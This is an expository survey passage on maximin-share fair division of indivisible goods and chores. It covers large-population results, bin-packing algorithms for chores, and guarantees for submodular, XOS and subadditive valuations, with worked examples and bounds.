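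In one example, 90 agents divide 30 goods of type x, 120 of type y and 60 of type z. Class U has 50 of the agents and class V has 40.

| Class | x | y | z | Maximin share | MMS partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 30 bundles xzz, 60 bundles yy |
| V | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 30 bundles x, 60 bundles yyz |

The supplier comes from class U. The 40 agents in V value xzz at 7 but yy at only 4, so they accept just 30 of her bundles. One bundle xzz and two bundles yy contain the same goods as one bundle x and two bundles yyz, so each swap turns three of the supplier's bundles into three that agents in V accept. After 13 swaps, 39 agents in V have their full shares, leaving 17 bundles xzz and 34 bundles yy. The last agent in V takes one of the bundles xzz, and the 50 agents in U take the rest, which they value at 8 each.

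The blocks do not have to grow with the number of agents. To prove this, Feige and Grinberg describe each possible swap by how many bundles of each composition it uses and produces. By Dickson's lemma, a result about lists of whole numbers, only finitely many of these swaps are minimal, meaning that they contain no smaller swap. Replacing the supplier's whole partition with the other agent's is one large swap, so it contains a minimal one. Removing that leaves another valid swap, which again contains a minimal one, and so on until nothing is left. With t types of good and at most q goods in a bundle, the number of bundles in a block is at most

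$$\left(\binom{t+q}{q}-1\right)(t+2)\,q^t.$$

For t = q = 3, this bound is 2,565, although the blocks in the example contain only three bundles.

If there are more than two classes, their swaps may need the same supplier bundles. A linear program determines how often to make each swap while reserving enough of the supplier's bundles of every composition. The number of constraints does not depend on n, so a corner solution uses a bounded number of different swaps, and rounding down leaves a bounded number of agents without a bundle. Each of these agents accepts at least a fixed fraction of the reserved bundles, so if n is large enough, they can all take one. The supplier's class takes the rest.

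### Doing without the spare agents

When there are many types of good, the proof divides the ranking into a limited number of intervals and treats the goods within most of them as if they were of one type. This requires short buffer intervals in which rounded values don't drop. In the paper with spare agents, Feige and Grinberg discarded the few agents whose values dropped inside a buffer. The new proof keeps these agents, but they can't choose bundles from their MMS partitions that contain goods from the buffers. The buffers are so short that each of these agents still has almost all of her n bundles to choose from.

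The earlier proof also used spare agents to complete the allocation after the rounding. In each step, a few agents gave up their bundles, and a group with one more member took their place, drawn from a large reserve of agents with similar valuations. Without spare agents, anyone who gives up a bundle must get another one. Feige and Grinberg therefore let a few agents exchange their bundles for others they also accept, so that one more agent can get a bundle. A version of the swapping argument limits the number of exchanges in each step, and the steps continue until everyone has a bundle.

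If all goods are large, this gives every agent her full share of the rounded values. The theorem for this case guarantees full shares when every value is a whole number from 1 to Q, each agent has an MMS partition with at most q goods per bundle, and n is large enough for Q and q. Counterexamples for arbitrarily large n must therefore use ever larger values or bundles.

The general theorem guarantees only 1 − ε because of small goods. If the small goods are worth enough in total, each agent can give up a small fraction of her small goods, which frees enough value for the agents without a bundle. If they are worth little, the proof cuts the ranking at a common point, much as Lin and colleagues do, and adapts the argument for large goods.

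### How many agents are enough

Lin and colleagues also bound how quickly the loss shrinks. Together with Ezra and Garbuz's counterexamples based on error-correcting codes, their result gives

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac1{\log^2 n}\right)\ \le\ 1-\alpha_n\ \le\ O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log\log n}{\log n}\right)^{1/8}\right).$$

The upper bound on the loss falls extremely slowly and includes a constant that the paper does not specify. Even with a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the bound would be about 0.83 for a million agents and 0.79 for eight billion. Huang and Zhou's guarantee of 7/9 already limits the loss to 2/9, or about 0.22. The new bound would improve on that only if the number of agents had more than a million digits.

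Feige and Grinberg give an explicit number of agents that is enough for a loss proportional to 1/q. For q ≥ 9, it is

$$2^{4q^2\log_2^2(2q)}$$

multiplied by another factor that is at least 1. For q = 9, this number already has about 1,700 digits. Apart from logarithms, the exponent grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^8$ in the bound by Lin and colleagues.

The theorem therefore does not improve the guarantee for any group of people that could exist, and 7/9 remains the best proven factor for five or more agents. The loss for large groups may be far smaller than these bounds allow, because the known counterexamples for large n force only a tiny loss.

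The best factor that holds for every number of agents is at most 20/21. By the theorem, $\alpha_n$ is above 20/21 for all sufficiently large n, so the worst case must occur at one of finitely many values of n.

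## Chores and valuations that are not additive

Agents dividing chores, such as housework or teaching duties, can be guaranteed results closer to their full shares than agents dividing goods. Goods that partly duplicate one another are harder to handle than goods with additive values, because most of the methods so far add up the values of individual goods.

### Shares for chores

A chore costs the agent who receives it. If $c_i(S)$ is the total cost of a set of chores S to agent i, her maximin share is

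$$\mathrm{MMS}_i=\min_{(P_1,\dots,P_n)}\ \max_{1\le j\le n} c_i(P_j),$$

the smallest possible cost of the most expensive bundle. In a β-MMS allocation, nobody's cost is more than β times her share, so β is at least 1 and a smaller β is better. An agent's share is never below her average cost per bundle. It is also never below the cost of any single chore, because some bundle has to contain that chore. A single good, by contrast, can be worth far more than a share.

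*Approximation Algorithms for Max-Min Share Allocations of Indivisible Chores and Goods* (Aziz, Rauchecker and colleagues, 2016) showed that full shares are sometimes impossible for chores too. The researchers adapted the instance with twelve goods, where each agent's values include a correction of +3 on good 17 and −1 on three others. With the same numbers as costs, full shares are possible. In agent 1's partition, she can take the bundle with item 17, which costs her exactly her share, and the other two bundles cost agents 2 and 3 one unit less than their shares. The researchers therefore reversed the signs of the corrections. Agents 2 and 3 then both need the bundle with item 17, because each of the other two costs them one unit more than their shares.

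In the round-robin algorithm, agents take turns picking the remaining chore with the lowest cost to them. Each agent's cost for her own bundle then exceeds her cost for any other bundle by at most the cost of one chore. Averaging over all n bundles shows that her cost is at most 2 − 1/n times her maximin share, and this bound is tight. Suppose three agents face six chores of cost 1 and one of cost 3, so each share is 3. After two rounds each agent has a cost of 2, and the next agent has to take the large chore, for a total of 5, or 5/3 of her share.

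Barman and Krishnamurthy avoided this by assigning chores from highest cost to lowest. Their algorithm gives each chore to an agent who envies nobody, and rotates bundles so that such an agent always exists. In the example, each agent ends up with a cost of 3. The general factor is (4n − 1)/(3n), which is below 4/3. An agent's final cost is at most her share plus (1 − 1/n) times the cost of the last chore she received. If that chore costs at most a third of her share, the factor follows. Otherwise, every earlier chore also costs more than a third of her share, so no bundle in her MMS partition can contain three of these chores. The algorithm then pairs them as well as she could have herself, so her cost is at most her share.

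### Packing chores into bins

Bin packing is the task of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. The first-fit-decreasing rule takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each in the first bin with enough room. Huang and Lu (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Approximating Maximin Share Allocation of Chores*, adapted this rule to agents with different costs. They order the instance as for goods and give each agent a cost limit of 11/9 of her maximin share.

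1. Start with an empty bundle and go through the remaining chores from most to least expensive.
2. Add a chore if at least one remaining agent would still find the bundle within her limit, and skip it otherwise.
3. At the end of the list, an agent whose limit covers the bundle takes it and leaves. The others return to step 1.

Nobody exceeds her limit, so the proof only has to show that no chores are left over. Consider the agent who receives the last bundle, and let her share be 1. Suppose a chore that costs her at most 2/9 remains. She was present while every bundle was filled, so adding this chore to any bundle would have raised that bundle's cost to her above 11/9. Each bundle therefore costs her more than 1, and the n bundles together cost her more than n. This is impossible, because her MMS partition divides all the chores into n bundles that cost her at most 1 each.

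For chores whose disutility to her is more than 2/9, Huang and Lu start from her MMS partition and exchange chores until it matches the algorithm's bundles. Most exchanges don't increase the disutility of any later bundle. The exception replaces one chore in a later bundle with two smaller ones, but this happens at most once per bundle, and the increase is small enough for the proof to work.

An example with four agents shows that the algorithm cannot guarantee every agent a cost below 20/17 of their share. All agents have the same costs for the chores: 9, 7, 6, 5, 5 and nine chores at 4. Each agent's share is 17, because the chores can be split into 9 + 4 + 4, 7 + 6 + 4 and two bundles of 5 + 4 + 4 + 4. If the limit on a bundle's cost is below 20, the algorithm makes the bundles 9 + 7, 6 + 5 + 5 and 4 + 4 + 4 + 4, which cost 16 each. The last agent is left with five chores that cost 20 in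 total.

Huang and Segal-Halevi (2023), in *A Reduction from Chores Allocation to Job Scheduling*, found the algorithm's exact factor. They showed that whenever it leaves a chore unallocated, the ordinary first-fit rule also leaves one unallocated on some instance with identical agents. To prove this, they evaluate every bundle using the last agent's costs and lower the cost of any chore that takes a bundle above her limit. Results from job scheduling then give the following factors.

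| Number of agents | Factor | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8/7 | 1.143 |
| 3 | 15/13 | 1.154 |
| 4 to 7 | 20/17 | 1.176 |
| 8 or more | 13/11 | 1.182 |

The factor of 13/11 is still the best known for an arbitrary number of agents. For two agents, cut and choose gives full shares.

Suitable limits are hard to find because raising a limit can make the algorithm fail. Huang and Lu give an example with four identical agents and chores that cost 5.1, 2.75 (four times), 2.5, 1.2 (twice) and 1 (nine times). With a limit of 7.5, the chores fill the four bundles exactly. With a limit of 7.6, the first bundle is 5.1 + 2.5, the next two are 2.75 + 2.75 + 1.2, and the last has room for only seven of the nine smallest chores. Other agents' costs can have the same effect as a higher limit, so limits that work for each agent alone may fail together. Huang and Segal-Halevi nevertheless found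 a search that guarantees 13/11 + ε in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε.

*Improved Maximin Share Approximations for Chores by Bin Packing* (Garg, Huang and Segal-Halevi, 2024) uses the same algorithm to guarantee 1-out-of-⌊9n/11⌋ shares. For example, eleven agents can each keep their cost within the share they would have with nine bundles, which is a looser limit than their share with eleven. The paper also proves that full shares are always possible if all costs come from a list in which each number is a whole multiple of the one before, such as 1, 3 and 9.

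### How close to full shares chores can come

Feige, Sapir and Tauber showed that when three agents divide nine chores, someone's cost may have to be at least 44/43 of her maximin share. Ezra and Garbuz raised this bound to 31/30 with four agents, two of each type below.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 19 | 40 | 31 | 37 | 16 | 37 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 31 | 59 |
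| Type 2 | 21 | 45 | 27 | 39 | 15 | 39 | 24 | 45 | 24 | 27 | 54 |

Each agent's costs total 360, and each maximin share is 90. The MMS partitions use the same letters as in the example for goods: abc, def, ghi and jk for type 1, and dgj, aek, bh and cfi for type 2. A computer check of all allocations found that some agent always has a cost of at least 93. The best factor for chores that holds for every number of agents is therefore between 31/30 and 13/11.

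Lin and colleagues proved, alongside their theorem for goods, that the factor for chores tends to 1 as the number of agents $n$ grows. They showed that the excess over 1 is at most of order $(\log\log n/\log n)^{1/24}$, a slower rate than for goods. Ezra and Garbuz showed that it is at least of order $1/\log^2 n$ by reversing the signs of the corrections in their construction for goods, as Aziz and colleagues had done with the twelve goods.

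### Three ways in which goods can interact

A bundle of goods may be worth less than the sum of its parts. Researchers usually study three classes of valuation, each containing the one before. In all three, adding a good never lowers a bundle's value.

A valuation is **submodular** if a good adds no more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. For example, an agent may value a set of cookbooks by the number of different recipes it contains. Another book then adds less value if the books she has already contain some of its recipes.

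A valuation is **fractionally subadditive**, or XOS, if the agent has several possible uses for the goods, each use gives every good a fixed value, and a bundle is worth its total under the best use. Suppose an oven and a mixer are worth 2 each for baking, and a saw is worth 3 for carpentry. The mixer adds nothing to the saw alone, but it adds 1 to the saw and oven together, because baking is then worth 4 and carpentry only 3. The valuation is therefore not submodular.

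A valuation is **subadditive** if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Suppose there are three goods, and any bundle of one or two is worth 1, while all three together are worth 2. This valuation is subadditive but not XOS. If it were XOS, some additive valuation would give the three goods values that add up to 2, with no pair worth more than 1, which is impossible.

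| Valuations | Best factor known for every n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular | 10/27, or 0.370 | 3/4 |
| XOS | 5/16, or 0.3125 | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | more than $1/(8(1+\log_2^* n))$ | 1/2 |

The iterated logarithm, log* n, is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. It is 4 for n = 65,536.

Both upper bounds come from examples with two agents. In Barman and Krishnamurthy's example for submodular valuations, the agents divide four goods arranged in a two-by-two grid. Both agents value any single good at 1, any three goods at 2.5 and all four at 3. Agent 1 values each row at 2 and every other pair at 1.5, while agent 2 values each column at 2 and every other pair at 1.5. Each agent's maximin share is 2, but if one agent gets a value of at least 2, the other gets at most 1.5.

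Suppose instead that agent 1 can use goods from only one row at a time, and agent 2 from only one column at a time. These valuations are XOS. Both shares are still 2, but every allocation now gives at least one agent a value of at most 1, so no guarantee above 1/2 is possible for XOS valuations.

### What fails without additivity

Cut and choose relies on a maximin share being at most an equal part of the total value. In the XOS example, the four goods together are worth only 2, so an equal part is 1, but the maximin share is 2.

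Ordering the goods no longer helps either. In both examples, every good by itself is worth 1 to each agent, so a ranking does not show which pairs are worth more. Replacing a good with one that is more valuable by itself can also make a bundle worse, for example if the new good duplicates another in the bundle.

*Simultaneous EF1 and approximate MMS allocations for submodular valuations* (2026) notes that removing one agent and one good is still safe for any valuation in which extra goods never lower a bundle's value, because it takes a good from at most one bundle of another agent's MMS partition. The rules that remove particular pairs or triples of goods fail because they depend on exchanging goods by rank. Merging two bundles that have lost goods may not help either, since the merged bundle can be worth no more than one of its parts.

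Bag filling fails for a different reason. The last good still adds at most its own value to a bag, but giving a bag away can hurt a remaining agent far more than the value she places on it suggests. Suppose there are ten agents and a hundred goods, divided into ten groups of ten. One agent can use only one group at a time, and each good in the group she uses is worth 1/10 to her. Her maximin share is therefore 1. If each of the other nine agents takes one good from every group, she values each of their bags at only 1/10, but the ten remaining goods are also worth only 1/10 to her.

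### Replacing the count of remaining goods

One way to prove a guarantee for XOS valuations is to compare what one agent gains from a transfer with what the others lose. The version below gives a factor of 1/5, which Ghodsi and colleagues proved.

Let every agent's maximin share be 1. Any agent who values a single good at 1/5 or more takes that good and leaves. Among the allocations to the n remaining agents, choose one that maximises the sum of their values, with each agent's value capped at 2/5. Suppose that some agent still receives a value of less than 1/5.

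Every good is worth less than 1/5 to her, so she can split each bundle of her MMS partition into two pieces worth at least 2/5 each. Any of these 2n pieces would raise her counted value by more than 1/5. To bound the others' losses, we take the use that determines the value of an agent's bundle and scale it down if the cap applies. The goods then have fixed values, so the losses from removing each of the 2n pieces separately add up to at most the bundle's counted value. Across all the other agents, these losses add up to at most 2(n − 1)/5, so removing some piece reduces their total counted value by less than 1/5. Giving her that piece would raise the sum of counted values, which contradicts the choice of an allocation that maximizes it.

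Later work raised the guarantee from 1/5 to 3/13 and then to 4/17. *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (Li and Sun, November 2026) raised it to 5/16. The proof uses simpler additive valuations, derived from the agents' true ones, to assign some goods whole and divide the others fractionally. It then rounds the fractions to whole goods, and sets each agent's target to allow for the value that rounding might lose.

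For submodular valuations, Barman and Krishnamurthy gave the first constant-factor guarantee, 1/10 of the maximin share. In their algorithm, agents take turns choosing the good that adds most to the value of what they already have. Ghodsi and colleagues improved the factor to 1/3, and Ben Uziahu and Feige improved it to 10/27 in 2023. If each good goes to an agent chosen at random, every agent's expected value is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of her share. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) turns this expectation into a guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε when no agent values any good at more than a fraction ε of her share.

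An allocation that gives every agent a full share can fail to exist with fewer goods when valuations are submodular than when they are additive. Feige's construction for three agents has one large good and four small ones. The large good is worth a full share to every agent. The small goods can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each agent needs a different split. Whichever agent takes the large good, the other two therefore cannot both receive full shares from the small ones. With additive valuations, three agents can always receive full shares when there are at most eight goods.

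### Towards a constant for subadditive valuations

Ghodsi and colleagues first proved a subadditive guarantee of order $1/\log m$ for $m$ goods, and later papers replaced $m$ with the number of agents, $n$. *Beating the Logarithmic Barrier for the Subadditive Maximin Share Problem* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2025) improved the guarantee to $1/(\log\log n)^2$. Combining its construction with a later rounding theorem by Feige gives $1/\log\log n$.

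The construction serves the agents in layers. In each layer, some agents receive separate bundles, each worth at least half the recipient's share. All the goods then become available again to the remaining agents, so each of them still has n separate bundles worth a full share each, and fewer agents are competing. When everyone has a bundle, the same good may belong to one bundle from each layer. Feige's theorem shows how to remove these overlaps at a loss proportional to the number of layers.

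Li and Sun's method needs fewer layers. Each waiting agent divides a budget among many independent attempts. In each attempt, she picks one of her n bundles at random and bids on its goods. One success is enough. If one agent in a thousand is still waiting, the earlier method leaves at most one in a million after the next layer, while theirs leaves fewer than one in $10^{28}$. The number of layers is at most 1 + log* n. This gives at least 1/30 of a share for any number of agents up to $2^{65{,}536}$, but the bound tends to 0 as n grows, so whether some constant works for every n remains open. For up to four agents, Christodoulou and colleagues reached 1/2, which matches the upper bound.

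Li and Sun also examined how much of the XOS structure a constant-factor guarantee requires. Under an XOS valuation, the goods in any bundle can be priced so that the prices add up to the bundle's value and no subset is priced above its own value. They weaken this condition by requiring such prices only for groups of goods, when the bundle is divided into at most q groups. Setting q = 2 gives all subadditive valuations, and setting q to the number of goods gives XOS. They guarantee 1/6 of the maximin share when q is at least n, and 1/4 when it is at least 2n. The proof of 1/5 above likewise needs prices for only 2n pieces, however many goods those pieces contain.
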